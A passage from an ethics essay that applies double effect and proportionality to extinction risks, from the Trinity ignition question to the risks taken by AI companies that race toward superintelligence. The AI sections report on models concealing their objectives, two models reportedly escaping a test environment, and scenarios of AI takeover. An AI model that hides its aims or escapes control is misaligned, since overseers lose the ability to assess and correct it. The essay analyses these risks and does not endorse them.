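Finnis thinks a community can settle questions of proportionality by custom and law. He sees no rational objection if it chooses to limit traffic to 10 miles per hour and accept slower travel, or to allow higher speeds and accept more accidents. But a man who drives at 60 and is hit by another car can't call the other driver negligent just for going faster than 10. This solution works for roads because most people who bear the danger also use the roads and have some say in the rules. Humanity has never agreed on a limit for extinction risks, and future generations could not take part in such an agreement.

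Finnis says that the goods at stake belong to persons "present and future". But the Golden Rule is hard to apply to people whom extinction would prevent from existing, because nobody would ever be in their position. Weighing offers a clearer way to include them, though it requires assigning them a number that is mostly guesswork.

### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller asked a small group of colleagues at Berkeley whether an atomic bomb might start a spreading fusion reaction in the air, since two nitrogen nuclei can release a lot of energy when they fuse. Robert Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, also in the group, recalled the episode in an interview that Horgan (2015) reproduces in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Bethe worked on the problem and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". Emil Konopinski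 later did much better calculations at Los Alamos.

The story of a numerical limit comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, she wrote that Compton would let the project proceed only if the chance of catastrophe was below three in a million. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is one-ninth as large.

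There are good reasons to doubt that anyone ever calculated either number. The physicist Adrian Kent, in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000), finds it hard to understand how a meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure. He infers that Compton probably did say it, because Compton apparently never corrected Buck. Bethe, however, wrote in 1976 that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and there had been "no chance whatever" of igniting the atmosphere.

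Konopinski, Teller and a colleague set out the physics in report LA-602, dated 1946, the year after the first test. According to Kent's summary, they concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the nitrogen reaction to spread, and that a reaction consuming the whole atmosphere was even less likely. Bethe insisted that the physicists were already certain of this before the test.

If Compton did set a limit of three in a million, it was much stricter than simple weighing would require. The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1945, so the limit allowed about 7,000 expected deaths, in a war that had killed tens of millions. Suppose he expected the bomb to save a million lives. With k at 1, and counting only the living, he could have accepted a risk of about 1 in 2,300. A limit of three in a million would have required either a k of about 145 or counting more than 300 billion future people.

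Compton may not have been weighing the risk against the benefits at all. In Buck's account, he said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". Taken literally, this rules out even a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction, so it fits badly with any numerical limit above zero.

The episode also shows that a proportionate reason can stop applying. The project began partly from fear that Germany would build the bomb first, but Germany surrendered two months before the test. Walzer stresses that proportionality is forward-looking, a comparison of the expected harm with what the attack will still achieve. Anyone who thought in July 1945 that there was a real risk to the atmosphere needed a reason for the test that still held after Germany's surrender.

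Bethe and Compton may also have faced different risks, given the evidence each had. Bethe had done the calculations and felt completely certain. He believed that Compton had never seen them and was still worried years later. A person in Compton's position could hardly claim to have minimised the danger if he had not read the calculations meant to rule it out.

### Consent and who gains

The Manhattan Project was secret, so nobody could ask the rest of the world whether it accepted the risk. If proportionality is a matter of weighing harms against benefits, the failure to ask may not affect it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a patient's consent does not naturally belong in a doctor's weighing of the two. A doctor may be right that a drug will do more good than harm and still need the patient's permission to give it.

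Consent is easier to account for in terms of fairness. Moschella discusses the case in which pushing a fat man off a bridge would stop a runaway trolley. She thinks someone could push him without intending his death, but that it would be unfair to force that sacrifice on him. If he chooses to jump to save the people on the track, she regards him as a hero.

A rule that everyone must consent would forbid every extinction risk. Infants can't consent, and a single hermit could prevent the space agency from deflecting the asteroid. A more reasonable test is whether each person has a good reason to accept the risk. Everyone has one in the asteroid case, because the device makes everyone safer.

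This is much harder to say when the benefits go to a minority. Suppose a hereditary disease will kill 200 million people who already know they have it, and developing a cure carries a 1% risk of extinction. The project passes the weighing test when k is 1, since 200 million is more than the 82 million expected deaths. The patients stand to gain far more than they risk, but about 80 million of the expected deaths are among people who have nothing to gain from the cure except, in some cases, the survival of someone they love.

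Now suppose the disease is an infection that anyone might catch. It will still kill 200 million people, but nobody knows which ones, so each person has about a 2.4% chance of dying from it. Exchanging that risk for the cure's 1% chance of extinction is in every living person's interest. Expected deaths are the same in both cases, but only the second project looks fair to everyone now alive. People put up with speeding ambulances for a similar reason, because they may need one themselves.

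If the main beneficiaries are a company's shareholders, most people have no such reason to accept the risk. The company could not compensate them after a disaster, because nobody would be left to pay or be paid. It would have to share the gains widely beforehand, and even a generous payment would not amount to consent from those who refused it.

### Safer and slower routes

A project can produce more good than harm and still fail the minimisation requirement because there was a safer way to do it. Finnis and colleagues describe a surgeon who removes a pregnant woman's cancerous uterus. The cancer is growing slowly, and waiting a few weeks would let the baby survive without much greater risk to the mother. If the surgeon operates at once, the baby's death is still a side effect, but they call the operation a seriously wrongful killing because it is unjust to the baby.

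The vaccine laboratory may face the same choice. Suppose it can start now with a 0.1% risk of extinction, or first spend five years improving containment, which would reduce the risk to 0.01%. The vaccine will save 500,000 lives a year until something replaces it 30 years from now.

| | Start now | Wait five years |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 15 million | 12.5 million |
| Expected deaths from extinction | 8.2 million | 0.82 million |
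| Lives saved minus expected deaths | 6.8 million | 11.7 million |

When k is 1, starting now looks justified compared with doing nothing, but not compared with waiting, because the delay would lead to 2.5 million deaths and prevent about 7.4 million expected deaths. The laboratory would have to wait almost 15 years before the delay led to more deaths than it prevented. Counting future generations, or giving harm more weight, strengthens the case for waiting.

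A slower route does not always defeat the justification. If the asteroid will arrive next year, a device that takes ten years to build is no alternative. Similarly, Finnis and colleagues condemn the early operation only because waiting would not have put the mother in much greater danger. The laboratory must therefore count the people who will die during the delay, but it can't treat the loss of a patent or a prize like a loss of life.

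Walzer describes two cases about who should bear the burden of caution. In both, an army has an acceptable plan for attacking a military target, and a junior officer proposes a change. The first change would make the soldiers safer but put more civilians in danger. The second would make civilians much safer at slightly more risk to the soldiers. Walzer is fairly sure that the army should reject the first change and a little less sure that it must adopt the second. A laboratory that removes an airlock to save money is making the first kind of change, and one that refuses to pay for a new airlock is rejecting the second kind.

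It is hard to say how much the agent must sacrifice to reduce the risk. McMahan notes that traditional just war theorists require combatants to take some extra risk to protect civilians but disagree about how much. Walzer adds that the precautions must not endanger the mission. For extinction risks, the agent's sacrifice will usually look small beside the stakes. Reducing the risk by one in a million prevents 8,200 expected deaths. A company that would spend $1 million to prevent one death should, by the same standard, be willing to spend $8.2 billion on that reduction.

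Some of the usual precautions don't help when the risk is extinction. The laws of war require attackers to warn civilians where possible, and require each side to move civilians under its control away from military targets, but humanity as a whole can't be evacuated. The agent has to reduce the danger at its source, perhaps by working with a weakened virus, or build refuges where some people might survive.

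### Is the condition too vague?

Critics of double effect, including the philosophers Nancy Davis and Alison McIntyre, object that the fourth condition is vague and leaves the justification to other principles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they argue that "proportionate reason" requires little more than that the good outweigh the bad. Once we identify the principles that explain why a particular harm is permissible, those principles justify the act, and the doctrine adds nothing. In war, for example, the duty to warn civilians does not follow from the distinction between intended and foreseen harm.

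Much of this is true on Moschella's version of the doctrine, because fairness and any other applicable norms determine whether a side effect is acceptable. Grisez points out that in some older Catholic textbooks, proportionality similarly depended on virtues such as justice and charity. Cataldo says the doctrine was never meant to be a comprehensive moral principle and describes it as a "threshold test" for acts with both good and bad effects.

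That defence is reasonable for bombing, where the doctrine rules out terror raids before anyone weighs harms against benefits. It is weaker for extinction, because nearly every dangerous project passes the test of intention, and only the fourth condition, proportionality, is left to separate the good projects from the bad. Davis and McIntyre's objection is therefore strongest here.

A vague condition can still rule out a great deal. Walzer admits that he can't say exactly how much risk soldiers should accept, but thinks we can sometimes say "not enough". The Anscombe Bioethics Centre observes that a small risk of fatal allergic reactions might be far less acceptable in an acne medicine than in one that saves lives. On any plausible reading, proportionality rules out a 1% risk of extinction for the sake of treating acne, as well as any risk of extinction that the agent could easily have removed.

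The disagreements begin with more valuable projects. Suppose the vaccine laboratory must choose between a 0.1% risk of extinction and no vaccine. The vaccine would save 15 million lives, which is more than the 8.2 million expected deaths, so the project passes if k is 1 and only people alive now count. It fails if k is 10, or if the calculation gives full weight to the next 100 billion people. On the fairness view, the answer depends partly on who is likely to catch the disease. Followers of double effect could therefore agree about what the laboratory intends and still disagree about whether it may go ahead.

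## Whether AI developers merely foresee the risk they create

Like the vaccine laboratory, companies that build advanced AI are trying to make something useful, and some of the people doing the work believe it could kill everyone. Several of these people have published their estimates of the risk and their reasons for taking it, so outsiders have unusually good evidence of what they intend.

### What developers aim at and what they admit

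Jacob Coxon researched how to train AI models for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and resigned in September 2026. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports his complaint that neither company was acting responsibly in the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to have the aims their makers want), publicly agreed with much of this. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quotes him as saying that Anthropic was trying its best, but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

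Hubinger's estimate covers AI from every developer, so it doesn't measure the extinction risk from Anthropic's policy alone. It also concerns future systems, not today's. ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026) reports that he called the risk from existing models "low" and worried about later ones that might improve themselves.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has estimated a 10% to 25% chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", whether because of the AI itself or because of people, organisations and states (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). Journalists often describe this as the probability that AI destroys humanity, but it could include disasters that many people survive. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish extinction from irreversible collapse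 and from humanity's permanent loss of control over its future. Such a loss of control need not kill anyone, so it might not involve the prohibition on killing.

The companies also acknowledge the danger officially. Anthropic told investors in its share prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, adds that Anthropic's models have become better at concealing their objectives, which may make it harder for the company to measure how well aligned they are. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the UN Security Council in September that "we could lose control of the future to AI". Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, report that he and Amodei also praised the technology's benefits, which for Altman included giving people more power over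 their own lives.

Anthropic claimed in a risk report that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. The evaluation group METR reviewed the claim in October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of the company's safeguards or alignment training.

### Who has applied double effect to AI

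Most published work on double effect and AI is about how machines should make decisions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, translate the doctrine's conditions into formal logic, so that engineers can build a system that meets them or check whether an existing system does. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022), a survey of such proposals, reports the objection that the doctrine allows bad actions as long as nobody intends them. This objection overlooks the proportionality condition, which the survey also lists.

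The Catholic Church has said much about AI in general. In its discussion of autonomous weapons, the Vatican note *Antiqua et Nova* (January 2025) mentions researchers' fears for humanity's survival. Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI. In October 2026 he told AI scientists that many of the right ethical principles are already known, but the institutions to put them into practice are missing.

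Very few authors have used double effect to judge the risks that AI developers take. Mangan's four conditions fit the case well enough, but the resulting verdicts extend the doctrine, and some of its defenders might not accept them.

### The four conditions in order

Training an AI model is not wrong in itself, so developers normally meet condition 1. A company could still fail it, for example by lying to a regulator about its safety tests. Making something one can't control, such as a weather balloon, is not wrong in itself either. The objection to an uncontrollable AI is about what it might do, which belongs under condition 4.

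The nuclear debate showed that an absolutist should look for any intended killing, not only intended extinction. Most AI development involves no intended killing, though military work may. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for fully autonomous weapons. A developer that allowed this use might be helping to kill people intentionally, although an absolute prohibition on killing does not usually protect combatants.

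Developers have their strongest case under condition 2, which requires that they intend only the good effect. If superintelligence turned out to be perfectly safe, the companies would still have everything they wanted, including scientific discoveries, profits and prestige, and they would be enormously relieved. If everyone died, all their plans would fail. They are also trying to reduce the danger, which would make no sense if they intended it. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, describes many former colleagues as terrified by the risks of the systems they were building.

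Condition 3 requires that the good not come about by means of the bad. Developers need an AI's intelligence to bring about the good, and the danger that comes with it does not help. A critic could say that they do choose the danger as a means, because an AI intelligent enough to cure cancer is also intelligent enough to design a plague. But a tactical bomber similarly needs a powerful explosion to destroy a factory, and the danger it poses to the people next door does not help destroy the factory.

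A high estimate of the risk doesn't change this. Believing that a project has a 10% chance of killing everyone is different from wanting it to, and 10% is far below the near-certainty at which some absolutists prohibit even foreseen killing. The commentator Cal Newport accused Anthropic of *threatening* to kill billions of people in a headline responding to Hubinger's post. That seems wrong, because people make threats to get something, and Hubinger wasn't demanding anything.

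Axios reports the more cynical view that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that favours them. If so, they use people's *belief* in the danger as a means, as the owner of the doomsday machine does. But they would have no use for the danger itself, because investors may pay more for a product that sounds powerful but not for one that will kill them.

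The second premise of the argument from double effect is therefore true of typical developers, because they do not intend extinction or even the risk of it. Condition 4 is much harder for them to meet. Under the weighing formula, a 10% risk of extinction requires a benefit worth more than 820 million lives. Developers must also show that they have minimised the risk.

### People who would welcome replacement by AI

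Some people don't think the end of our species would be a disaster. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom has defined "humanity" as "Earth-originating intelligent life". Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who write about the ethics of the far future, use "human" to include any descendants with at least comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. Under such definitions, an AI could kill every member of *Homo sapiens* without causing human extinction. So two people who both say they want to avoid extinction may want quite different things.

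The choice of definition makes no difference to the prohibition on killing, because someone who plans the deaths of eight billion people intends to kill them whether or not AI successors replace them. But the choice could make a large difference to proportionality. Someone who counts AI successors as future people may think that a takeover would preserve most of the value of the future, and so may accept a much higher risk to everyone now alive.

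A person can also welcome an outcome without intending it, like the company directors in Finnis and colleagues' example. A programmer who thinks AI would make better use of the Earth than people do, but who writes code only because the job pays well, doesn't intend anyone's death. It would still be alarming to put him in charge of safety, since he has little reason to minimise a risk that doesn't trouble him.

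An engineer who builds AI in order to replace people intends the replacement. Whether he intends killing depends on how he expects the replacement to happen. Torres says most people who favour human extinction reject violent methods. Benatar distinguishes a "killing-extinction" from a "dying-extinction", in which people stop having children, and accepts only the latter. An exception is the Gaia Liberation Front, a radical environmental group that has called for someone to exterminate humanity with engineered pathogens.

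If the engineer would consider his project a failure should people and AI live happily side by side forever, he is aiming at a world without people. If he also knows that people will not leave the world voluntarily, he can hardly claim that their deaths are a side effect.

### Accidents as warnings

People who are trying to *prevent* extinction can also end up intending harm. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher but won't stop her falling. It would be kinder to refuse. They argue that AI safety measures may be like the chalk:

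1. An AI safety failure is certain to happen.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the outcome is likely to be.
3. Safety measures make AI likely to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. Nobody should do something that they expect to make things worse.

The argument concludes that nobody should provide AI safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present it as a puzzle about which premise to reject. Step 1 is a strong assumption because they define a failure as an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths. Step 3 also seems false for some measures, such as a limit on how powerful a system may be.

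Someone who accepted the argument and withheld a safety measure would not necessarily intend the early accident. The person who refuses to give the climber chalk, for example, would be glad if the climber gave up and climbed down instead of falling.

A related proposal by Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and Hawthorne is more troubling. *Automation and Its Discontents*, by Sterri and Skjelbred, describes it as the idea that it might be better to let AI accidents happen and use them to win support for a ban on dangerous research. Campaigners who allow an accident *in order to* frighten the public need people to be hurt, or nearly hurt. Their plan uses harm as a means, as terror bombing does, except that they allow the deaths rather than cause them, like a doctor who withholds treatment so that the patient will die.

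Sterri and Skjelbred consider this strategy close to terrorism and doubt that it would work. Companies could dismiss a small accident as a fixable glitch, while a large one might come too late for a ban to help. An AI system might also behave well until it was powerful enough to take over, in which case there would be no warning.

Learning from an accident is different from arranging one:

| Plan | Does it need the accident? | Does it need people to suffer? |
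|---|---|---|
| Campaign for a slowdown after an accident that nobody wanted | No | No |
| Withhold a safety measure that would only make a later failure worse | No | No |
| Release a model to a few users to discover its faults | It needs any faults to show up | No |
| Allow a deadly accident in order to shock the public | Yes | Yes |
| Speed up automation so that angry workers demand a ban | No | Yes, though not to die |

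The employees who signed an open letter in July 2026 belong in the top row. After two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a closed test environment, more than 1,100 AI company employees asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development (Fortune, 2026). They used the escape as a warning, but there is no sign that they let it happen for that purpose.

A developer that releases a risky model to learn from the model's mistakes also usually foresees the harm without intending it, because it would learn just as much if it caught every fault before anybody was hurt. To justify the release, it must still show that it could not have found the faults in a laboratory.

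The bottom row is Sterri and Skjelbred's own suggestion. They would allow or even accelerate job losses from AI, in the hope that a global labour movement would then force governments to ban advanced research. They admit that this is ethically dubious, but defend it partly by saying that society usually regards automation as a permissible way to harm workers. That defence is weaker than it looks, because a firm that replaces its staff with machines to cut costs merely foresees their hardship, and would be happy for them to find better jobs the next day. Sterri and Skjelbred's plan would fail if the workers found better jobs so quickly, because it needs them to "feel the pain". Nobody intends to kill the workers, so an absolute ban on killing doesn't apply, but on Quinn's version of double effect the harm needs a stronger justification than an ordinary redundancy does.

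### Racing to be first

Coxon said that Anthropic's staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first", because they think no rival would be as responsible. A developer who reasons like this is choosing one danger to avoid a worse one, like the parent who throws a child out of a burning building. McIntyre would say that the developer intends to impose the smaller risk. On the view defended earlier, the developer only accepts that risk, because a perfectly safe AI would win the race just as well.

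A company that speeds up gives its rivals a reason to do the same, whereas the parent's running doesn't make the fire spread faster. The company may therefore help create the emergency it uses as its excuse for racing.

Governments may also want to stay ahead of their rivals. Some Americans argue that China must not be the first to build AI that can improve itself, because that would be an unacceptable geopolitical threat. A government that wanted the lead to coerce its rivals would be using their fear as a means, as in nuclear deterrence. Usually, though, it would want them to fear an AI it could control. It would be using the risk of *losing* control as a means only if it tried to frighten them with a system that might kill everyone.

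### When someone else does the killing

In many AI disasters, a terrorist or the AI itself would come between the developer's act and the deaths. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, classify such disasters by who intended to kill: a state, an institution, an individual, the AI or nobody. They count a catastrophe as intentional even if someone meant to kill only some people and almost everyone died as a result. Under double effect, however, the deaths that the killer did not aim at could still be side effects. The classification also doesn't show what the developer intended, since the developer may have had the same aims in all five cases.

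Under the old textbooks' standard of closeness, a harm is usually more remote when another person freely chooses to cause it. A shop that sells kitchen knives is not to blame for every stabbing, because knives are easy to get elsewhere and the few buyers who are murderers could not kill millions with one. A company has neither excuse if its model would let an amateur make a pathogen that he could not have made without it. The company also can't say that it had no warning. Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that criminals have already used AI in cyberattacks, and that misuse in biology could do even more harm.

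The AI's own agency is an even weaker excuse. If the AI is not a responsible agent, the developer must answer for releasing it, as an owner must for letting a dangerous animal escape. If it is a responsible agent, the developer still trained it, shaped its character and gave it access to the world, which no company does for a terrorist. A general who armed thousands of recruits without finding out whom they wanted to shoot could not put all the blame on the recruits. Leo XIV warned the AI scientists that legal personhood for AI risks obscuring human responsibility.

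Responsibility is hardest to assign when nobody intends to kill. In one of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios, robots gradually take over the economy and then politics. Farmland becomes more profitable for solar panels than for crops, so food runs short and people starve. No single decision kills everybody, and each landowner can say that one more field makes no difference. An absolute prohibition on intended killing would not apply to any of these landowners. A test of fairness works better, because each landowner can ask whether he would accept the result if everyone did the same.

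### Merchants or surgeons

A developer who says its work has a 10% chance of causing extinction and continues anyway may seem no better than Foot's merchants, who sold oil they knew was poisonous. Developers would prefer to compare themselves with a surgeon, who performs an operation that may kill the patient but is not a murderer if the patient dies.

Unlike the merchants, developers think disaster is possible rather than certain, and many sincerely hope to cure diseases or prevent a worse company from taking the lead. But Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher who responded to Coxon, named commercial pressure as one reason companies keep building. To the extent that a company runs the risk for money, it is doing what the merchants did, with a lower chance of far more deaths.

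A surgeon's patient has agreed to the operation, will benefit from it, and would usually be worse off without it. Most people never agreed to the development of superintelligence. Many of them stand to gain from it, but it is not clear that they are in enough danger without it to justify a 10% chance of death. A surgeon also knows how to finish the operation, whereas Anthropic, by Hubinger's account, does not yet have a plan for the most dangerous part.

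Both OpenAI and Anthropic hope that more powerful models will work out how to make their successors safe. That would mean starting a dangerous process without knowing how to complete it safely. The plan might work, but Anthropic admits in its prospectus that misaligned models could undermine the safety research they are helping to carry out.

Stating the risk openly is better than hiding it, because it gives governments and the public a chance to object. It would also make recklessness easier to prove, because a company whose senior staff have published their fears can't later say that it never thought of the danger.

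A typical developer therefore seems to fall between the merchants and the surgeon, and is closest to a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a whole town without asking. That surgeon could defend the operation only if the town were already in at least as much danger. Developers make this claim when they say that someone else would build the technology anyway.

### The claim that others would build it anyway

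The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* describes the situation as a trap in which nobody thinks they can stop alone, because doing so would leave the lead to whoever worries least.

An AI company might argue that the world would face the same risk without it. This can be a good defence if the risk is a side effect, because the company then adds nothing to the risk. It is no defence if the company intends to kill, just as a hired assassin can't excuse himself by saying that his client would have found someone else.

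If a rival would create the risk anyway, it would also deliver the benefits, so a company that ignores the risk for that reason can't take credit for cures the rival would have discovered. It can count only the difference it makes, such as getting the cures sooner. Suppose it brings superintelligence forward by one year and adds one percentage point to the risk of extinction, which is 82 million expected deaths. About 62 million people die each year from all causes, so even if the technology abolished death, having it a year earlier would save fewer than 82 million lives.

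A careful company has a better argument if its presence *lowers* the total risk. Some invented figures show how this could be true and still not be enough:

| What happens | Total risk of extinction | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| The careful company stops and its rival continues | 14% | 1,148 million |
| Both companies race | 12% | 984 million |
| Both companies slow down together | 3% | 246 million |

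Racing is better than stopping alone because it prevents 164 million expected deaths, but slowing down together would prevent another 738 million. If the careful company could help bring about a joint slowdown and doesn't try, it fails the minimisation requirement, even though it is right about what would happen if it quit.

The rival can also draw up the same table with the names reversed. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, complains that each American company claims to be the only one that would deploy the technology morally. At most one can be the most responsible, and each has an obvious interest in believing that it is the one. Outsiders should therefore want independent evidence before accepting the argument from any of them.

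Developers have made some effort to arrange a joint slowdown. Altman and Amodei asked the Security Council for international safeguards. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he favoured both voluntary slowdowns and binding rules for every company. In November 2026, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that each company show it has adequate safeguards before passing one.

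Companies face obstacles to agreeing on restraint. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI development or to create new global institutions to constrain it. Benton adds that companies could currently face antitrust liability if they agreed to restrain themselves together. These obstacles would excuse a company that has seriously tried to reach an agreement and failed.

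Pressure from rivals would not excuse everything that companies do while they race. OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (2026) objects that companies admit the catastrophic risks and then say they are locked in a race, which makes those risks worse. A company could answer this objection by promising publicly to slow down as soon as its main rivals do, and by letting outsiders check that it keeps its word. If it would keep racing even after they slowed down, they were not its real reason for racing.

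### Whether employees may take part

An engineer at one of these companies helps it race but doesn't decide whether it should. Catholic moral theologians have long distinguished two ways of contributing to someone else's wrongdoing. A person cooperates *formally* if he shares the wrongdoer's intention, and *materially* if he helps without sharing it. Formal cooperation is always wrong. Material cooperation can be permissible if what the helper does is acceptable in itself and he has a proportionate reason. The reason must be stronger if the wrong is very serious, if his help is closely connected to it, or if the wrongdoer could not easily manage without him.

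Fear of losing a job does not always excuse helping someone do wrong. In 1679, Pope Innocent XI condemned the opinion that a servant commits no grave sin by carrying the ladder for a master who is breaking in to rape a woman, if he does it for fear of dismissal or similar harm.

If an AI company's work is permissible, its employees have no wrongdoing to cooperate in. But if the company is taking a disproportionate risk, the wrong is the risk-taking, so an employee can cooperate formally without wanting anyone to die. The employee only has to share the plan that makes the project reckless, such as training the next model before anybody knows how to control it. A researcher who aims to finish that model before a rival finishes its own seems to share the plan. An accountant at the company probably cooperates only materially and remotely.

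Safety researchers are the hardest case. They intend to reduce the danger, so their cooperation is material, but it may still be important to the company. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), Bengio asked them to quit. He accepts that they have real reasons to stay, especially access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he argues that internal safety work does too little to slow the race and sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to release. If safety research mostly serves that goal, it is like chalk for the doomed climber. Bengio also offers an alternative. He founded LawZero, a non-profit that is hiring staff and trying to build AI that is safe by design.

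Others with similar fears have drawn different conclusions. Paul Christiano, who helped invent one of the main methods for training AI from human feedback, warned in September that "most people could die". Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team to reduce the risk. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, while Benton left for METR to assess the companies from outside. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had warned of the danger without saying what anyone should do about it.

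The usual reason for staying is that somebody worse would take the job. Benton says that many safety researchers feel caught between being replaced by less conscientious people and taking part in enormous harm. Being replaceable can help justify material cooperation, because a replaceable helper makes less difference to the wrong. It doesn't help justify formal cooperation, just as an assassin isn't excused because someone else would have done the killing.

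The stakes are so high that even a very small effect on the risk could decide whether a safety researcher should stay at her company. If she lowers the total risk by even one in a million, she has a far better reason to stay than most people ever have for keeping a job. She has an equally strong reason to leave if her work raises the risk by that much by letting the company release a dangerous model sooner. She can't be sure which she is doing, but she can look for evidence, such as whether the company has ever delayed a release because of something her team found.
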